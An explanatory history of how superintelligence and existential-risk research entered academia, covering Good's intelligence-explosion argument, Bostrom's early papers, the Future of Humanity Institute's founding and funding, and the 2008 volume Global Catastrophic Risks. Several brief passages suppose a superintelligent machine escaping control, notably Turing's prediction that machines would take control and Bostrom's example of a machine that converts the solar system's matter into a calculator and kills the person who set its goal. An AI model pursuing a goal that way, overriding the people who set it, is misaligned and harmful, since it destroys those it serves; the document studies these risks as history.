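# How superintelligence research gained academic standing, 2005 to 2014 and after

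## Superintelligence as a marginal subject before 2005

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Most writers on the subject have machines in mind, and they ask when such a machine might arrive, how fast the last steps would go, and whether humanity would survive. By 2015, an institute at Oxford studied these questions, Oxford University Press had published two books on them, grants funded research on them, and leading AI researchers had signed an open letter about them. In 2000, almost none of this existed. Enthusiasts argued about superintelligence on mailing lists, at meetings and in a few small journals, and universities mostly ignored the subject.

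### Good's argument of 1965

The central argument about superintelligence comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who was a statistician on Alan Turing's codebreaking team during the Second World War. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), published in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*.

1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses anybody at every intellectual activity.
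2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is better at it than people are.
3. People designed this machine. A better designer can therefore design a better one.
4. The better machine is a better designer still, and the process repeats. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. People need never invent anything again, because the machines will do it for them.

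Good did not state the third step explicitly, but the argument depends on it. He made the fifth step conditional on the machine being "docile enough" to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who later did most to bring the subject into universities, ended his quotation of Good just before this condition in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), and organism.earth's page of quotations from Good does the same. The passage from Bostrom's 2014 book that Bookmate reproduces includes the condition.

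Good's argument gives a reason to expect a second, better machine, but no reason to expect that the improvements stay large. If the first redesign makes the machine 10 per cent better, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, the improvements never end, but the machine never becomes more than about 21 per cent better than it was at the start. Whether there is an explosion depends on how much each gain in intelligence adds to the next, and the five steps do not establish this. James Barrat, who wrote a popular book on the dangers of AI, therefore overstated the argument's strength when he called Good's passage a "simple and elegant proof" in an extract on Gizmodo.

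Good wanted the machine built. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early, and he thought it "more probable than not" that this would happen within the twentieth century. The body of the paper is about the brain, and only a few sentences discuss the intelligence explosion. Good modified a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb to propose a "subassembly" theory of human thought, and he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuits.

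Versions of the idea existed before 1965. Muehlhauser's timeline of early writing on the subject, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), includes one by Good from 1959 and Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Oddly, little came of the idea. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good repeated the forecast and suggested that someone start an association to deal with the dangers. According to the Alignment Forum's *History of AI Risk Thought*, he hoped for a thorough discussion within about ten years, but it did not come. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), a scholarly history, describes most thinking about human-level AI before 2000 as "extremely speculative".

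A few writers did reach a wider public. The roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children* with Harvard University Press in 1988. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this the "singularity", which in the literature on superintelligence usually means an intelligence explosion and its consequences. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier used the word for accelerating technology in general. These writings did not form a research literature, in which scholars respond to one another's work.

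### The mailing lists and the associations

The people who did answer one another were mostly transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. Bostrom's history describes their early organisations in detail, though he helped to run one of them. Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 ("extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy) and the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute held conferences, but its email list probably mattered more. Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg (then a neuroscience student in Sweden) and a young American named Eliezer Yudkowsky all argued there. Bostrom admitted that the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly", but thought the best were well ahead of anything in print. The postings were not peer reviewed, and people outside the list were free to ignore them.

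Many of the people who discussed superintelligence also favoured libertarian politics and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. By Bostrom's own account, cryonics had the reputation of a macabre scam. A philosopher who first met Good's argument in this unusual setting had some excuse for not pursuing it.

On 2 February 1998, Bostrom wrote to the list from the philosophy department of the London School of Economics about a new World Transhumanist Association, which he had founded with the British thinker David Pearce. Bostrom's *Announcement* (1998) gave the association's aim as "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". The association published the *Journal of Transhumanism*. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and volunteers did all the work.

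Yudkowsky, who was self-taught and had left high school early, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 as a non-profit outside any university. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on threats to humanity's survival, place him among those who thought the singularity was a good thing and wanted to help bring it about. According to Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, his excitement later turned to terror. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues later wrote that the institute's purpose was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

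The Singularity Institute published most of its early papers itself. In 2004, Yudkowsky argued that simple rules, such as Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, would have deadly side effects. He instead proposed a machine that would work out what people would decide if they were better informed and better at reflection. Bostrom's history discusses these ideas in its chapter on academic work, but describes Yudkowsky as "an independent scholar".

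### Bostrom's papers, 1998 to 2003

Bostrom wrote for mailing lists and journals at the same time, sometimes in nearly the same words. In August 1998 he posted an *FAQ* entry to the Extropians list that defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) opens with almost the same definition.

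That paper estimates the human brain's computing power and when computers would match it. Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5 × 10³ synapses per neuron, about 100 signals a second per synapse and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴, based on the retina. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and Bostrom's between 2015 and 2024. Taking software into account, Bostrom thought there was a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

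The software half of the argument was much weaker. It depended on neuroscientists soon working out the brain's learning rules, and Bostrom doubted backpropagation, which engineers now use to train large models, because it seemed to scale badly. The paper appeared in the *International Journal of Futures Studies*, a small journal whose standing is now hard to establish. *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* reprinted it in 2006.

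*Existential Risks* (2002) had more influence. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that, if it came to pass, would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Beard and Torres date the whole field from this paper, because Bostrom treated all such threats as one category and counted lost potential along with extinction. He sorted the catastrophes into four kinds:

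- bangs, in which intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster;
- crunches, in which people survive but never develop into something beyond the human;
- shrieks, in which they do so only in some narrow and undesirable form;
- whimpers, in which a posthuman civilisation gradually loses whatever made it valuable.

The "crunch" category clearly has transhumanist origins. It includes a future in which humanity lives on contentedly in its present form but can never become posthuman. Readers who see no loss in that future will not accept the category as it stands.

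Bostrom ranked superintelligence high on his list of dangers. In his example, a machine's makers mistakenly set a subordinate goal as its supreme one. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

The 2002 paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, formerly the *Journal of Transhumanism*. The journal used referees; Oxford's repository lists Bostrom's 2005 history, also published there, as peer reviewed. But the journal began as the publication of an association that Bostrom co-founded, so a paper in it was poor evidence that anyone outside the transhumanist movement was persuaded.

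In 2003 *Futures*, an established journal of futures research with no tie to the transhumanists, published *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, which Bostrom had written in 2000, along with a symposium of commentaries and his reply. He argued that machines of human-level intelligence might well arrive within fifty years, that copying them would cost almost nothing, that machines far beyond the human level would soon follow, and that these would be independent agents rather than mere tools. He also granted the gap in Good's argument. Further improvements might get harder to find once researchers had made the easy ones, and he saw no clear way to predict whether they would. The symposium is the best counterexample to the claim that nobody discussed the subject in journals before 2005, but its likely readers were futurists, and few philosophers or AI researchers would have come across it.

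Two more of Bostrom's 2003 papers did appear in journals that philosophers read. *The Philosophical Quarterly* published his argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, and *Utilitas* published "Astronomical Waste", on the value lost by delaying the settlement of space. As Beard and Torres set out the second argument, 10¹³ stars in our supercluster with room for 10¹⁰ people around each would make 10²³ lives a century, so anything that forecloses such a future forfeits an enormous amount of value. Neither paper depended on a predicted date for thinking machines, which may well have helped them get past referees.

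### The markers of academic standing

Outsiders have to use indirect signs to judge whether academia has accepted a subject, because universities and scholars never vote on it. Some of these signs are much stronger evidence than others.

An academic post is the most visible sign of standing, but Bostrom's early posts did not show that superintelligence had become a respected subject. He was teaching at Yale in 2001 and was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty by 2003. Departments hire philosophers for their whole body of work, and his included a 2002 book on observation selection effects, the biases that arise because evidence needs someone there to observe it. His colleagues could respect that book without respecting his work on superintelligence. Posts for work on humanity's long-term prospects came only in 2005, when Oxford founded the Future of Humanity Institute with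 Bostrom as director.

Funding shows that a funder was convinced, not that the research will succeed. This is true whether a research council asked specialists to compare applications or a rich donor liked a conversation, though these are different kinds of judgement. Funding can also go to work that shares a field's name but not its original idea. Eric Drexler made nanotechnology famous in the 1980s as a way of building almost anything atom by atom. By 2005, Bostrom noted, worldwide nanotechnology funding ran to billions of dollars, but little of it went to anything like Drexler's scheme.

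Referees who approve a paper judge it competent and new enough by the standards of their own field, without vouching for its conclusion. How much their approval means depends on the field. Referees for a futures journal can assess a paper as a forecast but may not know whether the neuroscience in it is right.

University presses send manuscripts to academic readers, and scholars usually have to approve the contract. The imprint therefore shows that some qualified people considered the book a serious contribution. It does not certify that the thesis is true, and the same press would also publish a good rebuttal. One such book does not establish a field either. Harvard University Press published *Mind Children* in 1988, but ten years later superintelligence was still discussed mainly on mailing lists.

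Replies from established scholars may be the best evidence of academic standing, because a reply takes time that the scholar could have spent on something else. A reply shows that the claim seemed worth answering, but not that the scholar agreed with it, since most replies in philosophy are objections. A reply that an editor commissioned also counts for less than one that a scholar chose to write unprompted. Silence is harder to interpret, because scholars may have considered an argument and found it worthless, or never have heard of it. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers remarked on the silence about the singularity.

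Textbook coverage is the last stage in a subject's gaining academic standing. Once the standard textbooks cover a question, teachers in the discipline regard it as part of what students should know. Coverage does not mean the answer is settled, and some textbook errors have lasted for decades.

A field can gain academic standing without high-quality scholarship. Bostrom's history includes an example from bioethics, where he thought the scholarship "frequently underwhelming" and the method unclear. The field flourished anyway because doctors, hospital boards and politicians had hard decisions to make and wanted advice, whereas nobody in 2000 needed advice about a superintelligent machine.

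### Counting the papers

Bostrom later tried to measure the neglect. In August 2012 he searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, his 2013 article in the journal *Global Policy*, shows the number of papers for each phrase in a bar chart with a scale that runs to 1,000, and "human extinction" has the fewest.

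The chart works very well as a joke but is a rough measurement, mainly for a reason Bostrom conceded in a note. He wrote that scholarly treatments of human extinction as such were rare, and he could name only a handful, but that a great deal of academic work bears on particular threats. A study of asteroid impacts or nuclear winter may never use the words "human extinction", so a search for the phrase will miss it, whereas papers on dung beetles almost always use that name. Bostrom also chose the comparisons himself, presumably for effect, in an article in which he recommended more funding for research on existential risk.

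The gap between the bars is still hard to explain away entirely, at least for work on extinction in general. The chart is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because none of the four phrases concerns machines. Bostrom worried in the article that new money for existential risk research would go to the lesser dangers, which established disciplines could study with familiar methods, rather than to machine superintelligence.

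## An institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2010

A gift from James Martin funded the first university posts for the study of humanity's long-term prospects. Martin was an IT entrepreneur who had studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and grown rich by writing, lecturing and consulting on computers. In June 2005 he endowed a school for interdisciplinary research at Oxford, and a small part of the money paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute ("the Institute").

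### James Martin's gift

Ough puts the gift at more than £70 million. The Oxford Martin School, in *Dr James Martin*, calls it the largest benefaction in the university's history of more than 900 years. At the time, the Independent, in *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems*, and Physics Today, in *Oxford tackles the future* (2005), reported a lower figure of £60 million, then about $100 million. Martin may have added to it later. The university invested the money to provide about £3 million a year for research indefinitely.

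The new James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, had a small central staff and a changeable set of research institutes. Times Higher Education's *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems* called these the "hub" and the "spokes". The record only partly explains how Bostrom came to run one of the institutes. According to Ough, who interviewed him, Bostrom heard of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, the use of technology to improve healthy people's abilities. Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office, which deals with donors. The university set the Institute up for three years.

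Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* gives one version of an institute story in which Bostrom sat next to Martin at one of Oxford's dinners for its biggest donors, and the conversation won Martin over. Bostrom cannot confirm the details. He no longer recalls which dinner happened when, and he says there was no single turning point. Martin died in 2013. The story of the dinner is second-hand, though the two men did know each other, since Bostrom appeared in a documentary that Martin made.

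With or without the dinner, the Institute began because a rich man liked the idea and Oxford accepted his money. There is no sign that specialists compared Bostrom's proposal with rival ones, as a research council would have required. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a final report by one of Bostrom's first recruits, implies that the proposal would have done badly in such a comparison. Academic funders like prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in some discipline, and by Sandberg's account the Institute began with none of these.

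Martin did not single out thinking machines either when he explained the gift. The Independent listed climate change, ageing, inequality and epidemics among the School's subjects. He believed that the twenty-first century would make or break humanity, and that university researchers had become too specialised to deal with it. A philosopher who had also studied physics and computational neuroscience had the kind of breadth he found lacking.

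### The first money and the first staff

Little of the endowment money reached Bostrom's institute. According to Sandberg, the School's first grant and its extensions came to £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012. That is roughly £200,000 a year, about 7 per cent of the endowment's expected yield. Sandberg also lists the institute's main funding sources up to 2016.

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
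| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006 to 2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, Future of Technology programme | 2012 to 2014 | £1.2 million |
| One private donor, as a supplement to that programme | same programme | £225,000 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013 to 2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |

By his reckoning, the School supplied 60 per cent of the Institute's funds between 2005 and 2016, Amlin 20 per cent and private donors 20 per cent. These shares add up to 100 per cent without the European Union, which paid for the Institute's first major project, so they probably omit some project grants. They still show that the Institute depended heavily on one donor's school.

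The Oxford Martin School's own pages give different dates for the end of its support. *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the year direct funding stopped, while a news item, *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), gives 2015. The 2012 date probably refers to the original grant, and the 2015 date to the second grant, which, according to the School's page *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, funded that programme from 2011 to 2015. Institute researchers did much of the programme's work.

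By Anders Sandberg's count, the Institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years. Sandberg, whom Bostrom knew from the Extropians' mailing list, came to Oxford for an interview in July 2005. He explained some neuroscience to the philosophy faculty's staff, mentioned that he could design websites, and started work in January 2006. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists three more research fellows as arriving by the end of 2006: Rebecca Roache for the ethics of enhancement and new technology, Rafaela Hillerbrand for decisions under risk, and Nicholas Shackel for theoretical ethics. With Sandberg, that makes four, one more than he counted, perhaps because another programme paid for one of them. None of the three new fellows had AI as a research topic.

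The Institute's staff had temporary contracts and worked in an ugly office block, Littlegate House, but they didn't have to teach. They shared the offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which had opened in 2003. Sandberg says the Institute grew up "inside and alongside" the Centre for a long time. The Centre's philosophers worked on questions that their colleagues already recognised as ethics, and the Institute could present its own work as an extension of theirs. Bostrom and Sandberg also lodged in the house of Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the time, which gave them a personal connection to the discipline whose approval they needed.

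### Work that other academics would accept

The Institute's first major project was ENHANCE, a European study of the ethics of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. The entry in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists Bristol as the coordinator and cognition, mood, sporting performance and life extension as the areas of study. Oxford studied cognition. In its science programme for 2004, the EU had asked for work on the ethics of research that enhances mental and physical capacities, so nobody had to persuade it that the subject mattered. Philosophers now had public funding to study a subject that had interested transhumanists for years.

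Sandberg says openly that the Institute produced the "deliverables" its grant required and used the room this gave it to pursue the questions it cared about more. Its members felt strong pressure to write papers that were "academically legible", meaning that academics outside the group could recognise them as contributions to a subject they knew. The same pressure affected hiring, because faculty members from outside the Institute sat on the appointment panels and had to understand each candidate's work. Bostrom must have lost some candidates he would have liked. But the appointments are better evidence of academic standing than Martin's money was, since people with no stake in the Institute's ideas had to agree to them.

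A July 2006 paper by Bostrom and Toby Ord, a philosopher who had trained in computer science, is a good example of legible work. It proposes a "reversal test" for arguments against enhancement. Someone who holds that raising human intelligence would make things worse is asked whether lowering it would make things better. If they say no, they believe that intelligence is already at or near its best possible level, and they owe a reason for thinking so. Without one, their objection may be no more than a preference for the status quo. A reader can accept or reject the test without any view about superintelligence. Bostrom and Sandberg's 2009 article on cognitive enhancement, in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, was the Institute's most cited by 2011, according to Timelines Wiki.

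The Institute produced a great deal of such work. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it counted 40 journal papers, with another 32 in preparation, 43 other articles and book chapters, 5 books, and 20 reprints and translations. That is about two journal papers a month from a handful of people, though the total presumably includes much that members would have written anywhere. One of the Institute's 2007 books listed by Timelines Wiki, a collection of essays on Wittgenstein that Guy Kahane co-edited, is respectable philosophy but has no obvious connection with the future of humanity.

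People at the Institute knew that they had spread themselves thin. Sandberg reproduces a complaint that, without unrestricted money, "we have to chase academic funding pots", and that this forced the group into less relevant work. The writer was partly appealing to private donors, asking them not to hold the less relevant papers against the Institute, and so had reason to blame a shortage of donations. But the complaint fits the publication record. The Institute did begin to receive private money, with about ten gifts between 2008 and 2010.

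The Institute also sought an audience outside the universities. Peter Taylor, a research associate, started the Lighthill Risk Network to put scientists who study risk in touch with insurers, who wanted advice about disasters. In November 2006 the group blog *Overcoming Bias* began with the Institute's support. Its posts did not need peer review and did not add to the Institute's publication count. Early contributors included Bostrom, Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, so the old mailing-list argument continued in public, now with a link to Oxford.

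### How little of the work concerned AI

The Future of Humanity Institute's first web page set out four programmes. Two dealt with human enhancement, one with global catastrophic risks, and the fourth with future technologies in general. The page mentioned artificial intelligence once, in the fourth programme, as an example alongside molecular manufacturing.

Sandberg's report gives two accounts of this period. He describes AI in one passage as a major focus "since the earliest days", but writes in another that the danger from AI had long been among the risks that most worried the group but was not yet a core part of its academic research. The second account better fits what the Institute did. It held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011 and hired its first technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012, after Bostrom had begun the book that became *Superintelligence*.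 Until then, the Institute had won most of its academic acceptance for work on other subjects.

Bostrom wrote most of the exceptions. In 2006 he published a paper in *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* on the "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He later applied the idea to the first superintelligent machine. The Institute's more prominent papers on risk were about physics and probability.

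### A bound on doomsday in *Nature*

In December 2005, within months of the founding, *Nature* printed a short note by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An extended version, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom 2005), gives the full argument. It starts with a particle collider at the Brookhaven laboratory in the United States. Some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole or a lump of "strange" matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Others feared vacuum decay, in which empty space tips into a lower energy state and destroys everything at the speed of light. The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth.

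Tegmark and Bostrom objected that observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived, however rare those are. Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, people in a very lucky region would see a long past without such a disaster. The Earth's survival alone therefore proves little about how often these disasters happen. Bostrom had discussed this kind of selection effect in his 2002 book.

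They then looked for evidence that the selection effect does not spoil.

1. Suppose disasters strike at a constant rate, on average once in every τ years. A region then has a chance of e^(−t/τ) of surviving for a time t.
2. If τ is short, few regions last long. Most observers will then live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, before disaster reached their region.
3. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late. From published estimates of when habitable planets formed, one can calculate how improbable such a late date would be for any value of τ.
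4. This rules out any τ below 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, and any τ below 1.1 billion years with 99.9 per cent confidence. Natural disasters of this kind therefore strike at most about once in a billion years.
5. The Brookhaven safety report held that nature sets off such events at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would. Dividing one in a billion by 1,000 gives a risk from accelerators of at most one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) a year.

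Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, replied almost at once in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005). He argued that the second step fails for most of the disasters in question. An asteroid, for example, can destroy a planet only after the planet exists. If such disasters come at a constant rate, a planet that formed late has the same chance of surviving its first few billion years as one that formed early, so the Earth's formation date gives no information about τ.

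This seems right for asteroids and for lumps of strange matter. It is much weaker against vacuum decay, which would ruin a region of space before any planet formed there. The extended version, dated 18 December, thanks Kent among others for finding loopholes in the first draft. It uses the Earth's formation date only for vacuum decay. For black holes and strange matter, it relies on other evidence, such as the survival of the neighbouring planets and the abundance of very old stars.

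Kent also objected that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the physicists behind the safety report could show only that natural events were 10 times as frequent as accelerator events, in which case the last step gives one in ten billion. He also disputed that one in a trillion was "reassuringly small" when the loss would include every future generation. This was especially awkward for Bostrom, whose own "Astronomical Waste" estimated 10²³ possible lives a century. By its reasoning, a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing the future means an expected loss of 100 billion lives for each century of that future.

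None of this bears directly on superintelligence. Tegmark and Bostrom excluded disasters that become possible only once people have developed some technology, and the nearest thing on their list to a dangerous machine is a hostile race of space-colonising robots from elsewhere. Publication in *Nature* nevertheless brought the new Institute a far larger scientific readership than Bostrom's earlier papers on risk had reached. Tegmark shares the credit, and NASA and other American funders paid for the research.

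### The chance that a risk estimate is wrong

The Brookhaven collider had run for five years on a safety argument with a hole in it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, drew a general lesson from cases like this, and the *Journal of Risk Research* published their paper in 2010. Suppose a report concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound, and no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability that matters is then

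P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. The report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose a careful reader thinks the argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed the catastrophe remains unlikely, again at one in a thousand. The two terms are

- P(X|A) P(A) = 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion;
- P(X|not A) P(not A) = 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

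The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9 per cent of it comes from the second term. The report's figure hardly affects the total, which would still be about one in a million if that figure were one in a trillion.

One in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. Under a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is presumably higher still.

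Ord and colleagues identified three ways an argument can go wrong. The background theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew of radioactive heating. The theory may be good but the model too narrow. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the reactions of one form of lithium. Or the calculation may contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. An argument is reliable only if its theory, model and calculation are all sound, and small chances of error add up. One analysis behind the Brookhaven report took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion a year. With a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, the whole argument has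 a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, far more than the risk it was meant to measure.

Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty can lower an ordinary estimate as easily as raise it, but a probability of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so nearly any error pushes it up. They also apply the method to their own argument. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the argument fails and the reader should have believed the report, the weighted average of the two answers is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

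Ord and colleagues concede that P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, is usually the most difficult term to estimate. The result depends heavily on it. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total drops to about two in a billion, only double the original figure. A flaw in a safety paper does not make the experiment dangerous, and many bad arguments have true conclusions. The formula gives readers a good reason to distrust the one-in-a-billion figure, but they have to look elsewhere for a better estimate.

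This matters for their main case, the Large Hadron Collider at CERN near Geneva. They supposed, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the machine. With 6.5 billion people alive, the second term would have to stay below 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent, and they thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument. A physicist might well find 0.15 per cent absurdly high, but their practical advice to use several independent arguments, in case some fail, holds either way. They praised a 2008 analysis of the collider for doing this. It argued that any black holes would quickly decay, that stable ones would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, the long lives of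 dense stars would still rule out the dangerous kinds.

The method has a modest use in the debate about superintelligence. A sceptic who calls a dangerous machine impossible is claiming that P(X|A) is zero, but P(X) can still be well above zero if the sceptic's argument might be wrong. This weakens the case for confident dismissal without supporting any particular estimate of the danger. The same correction lowers the estimates of people who argue that catastrophe is nearly certain.

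### A roadmap for brain emulation

The Institute's most detailed early study of a route to human-level machine intelligence was about brain emulation rather than AI. In May 2007 the Institute invited specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology to Oxford for two days to discuss whether a computer could run a copy of a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) developed the results into *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report of more than 100 pages. The idea is to scan a particular brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. Such a mind could be copied like any other program, and the economic effects might be immense.

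In their terms, an emulation reproduces all the relevant properties of a system, including the inner causes of its behaviour, while a simulation reproduces only some. An emulation of a brain has to stay within the range of what the original might have done, but it need not predict what the original would have done next, since brains are noisy and probably chaotic.

The plan depends on the hypothesis, which nobody could yet test, that engineers would not need to understand how a brain produces intelligence. They would need a complete record of its parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. The roadmap requires less insight than Bostrom's 1998 forecast did, and far more data, although the local rules would still have to cover how connections between neurons change with experience.

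Sandberg and Bostrom knew that a technology that has not been built invites vague claims. They therefore followed what the writer Nick Szabo called "falsifiable design", which holds that anyone who proposes such a technology should list the untested assumptions and describe experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. The report covers scanning, image processing, models of neurons and computer power in turn, and leaves ethics and personal identity for later workshops. The Institute published it in its own series, and Sandberg and Bostrom called it a first draft. They thought emulation had a well-defined goal that might be reached by extrapolating from current technology, but wrote that there was no clear measure of how far artificial intelligence was from success.

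## Global Catastrophic Risks, 2008

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), published by a university press, was the Institute's other large project of 2008. Its 22 chapters covered disasters that might strike the whole world, and one was about superintelligent machines. Milan Ćirković was an astrobiologist at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade. The idea for the book dates from his visit to Oxford in 2004, a year before the Institute existed.

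### The volume and its contributors

The editors used "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for any risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. They counted a pandemic that kills 10 million people but not an earthquake that kills 10,000, and left the boundary between the two vague. Existential risks are the most severe kind of global catastrophic risk.

Bostrom and Ćirković knew that a book on everything from volcanoes to tyranny might look like a jumble, so they gave reasons for covering these dangers together. Some of the disasters work in similar ways. A large asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and dust into the air and cool the climate. The same errors of judgement affect estimates of very different dangers. Money and attention are also limited, so somebody has to compare the dangers with one another.

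| Part | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Background | the far future of the universe, human evolution, beliefs about the end of the world, errors of judgement, risk analysis, insurance, public policy |
| Risks from nature | super-volcanoes, comets and asteroids, supernovae and other cosmic hazards |
| Risks from unintended consequences | climate change, pandemics, artificial intelligence, physics experiments, social collapse |
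| Risks from hostile acts | nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology, totalitarian government |

Several contributors had built their reputations independently of the Institute. Frank Wilczek, a 2004 Nobel laureate in physics, wrote on accelerator disasters. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and legal scholar, wrote on public policy. Others came from the old transhumanist circle. Hanson wrote on social collapse, and James Hughes of the World Transhumanist Association wrote on beliefs about the end of the world. Yudkowsky, who had no university post, wrote two chapters, more than anyone except the editors.

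Bostrom (2009) counted only three serious books and one major paper on existential risk in recent years. The books were by Posner, the philosopher John Leslie and the astronomer Martin Rees, and the paper was Bostrom's own, from 2002. Three of these four authors wrote for the volume, and its editors thanked Leslie for first interesting them in extreme risks.

Rees, then president of the Royal Society, wrote the foreword, most of which is about nuclear weapons, climate change, the loss of species and engineered viruses. In a passage on the later twenty-first century, he repeated Good's idea that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention people need ever make, and he asked readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas that seem close to science fiction. This was far from an endorsement, but few scientists of his rank had publicly said even that much.

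### AI beside asteroids and pandemics

The AI chapter comes between the ones on pandemics and particle accelerators. At 38 pages, it is the second longest in the book, after the one on nuclear terrorism. Climate change has 22 pages and asteroids 16. The editors warned readers not to judge how serious a risk was by its page count.

*Global Catastrophic Risks* presented AI as one possible disaster among many. Until then, scholars who encountered the subject at all had usually met it as a forecast about computers or as part of the transhumanist programme. Now readers could ask the same questions about it as about an asteroid: how likely it was, how bad it would be, and what anyone could do beforehand. The editors also defended including risks with little data behind them. They saw a continuum between well-measured and speculative risks, and wrote that studying only those that suit rigorous methods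 would be "misplaced scientism" because it would leave out many of the largest. Their defence is fair, but it sets no limit on how little evidence a risk can have, so it would also justify including any sufficiently large disaster that somebody could describe.

The book's case for AI risk lacked the kind of evidence available for other risks. William Napier, an astronomer, could estimate the danger from asteroids using craters and telescope surveys. An object one or two kilometres across might disrupt civilisation, and one of ten kilometres would have a good chance of ending the human species. A search costing NASA about $4 million a year aimed to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre by the end of 2008. For superintelligent machines, there were no near misses to count, and nobody could say how large a machine had to be to cause comparable harm. Bostrom and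 Ćirković acknowledged that AI was not an "ongoing or imminent" risk and that its seriousness was more open to dispute than that of pandemics, but they wrote that in the long run it was arguably the main challenge facing humanity.

### Yudkowsky's case for worrying about AI

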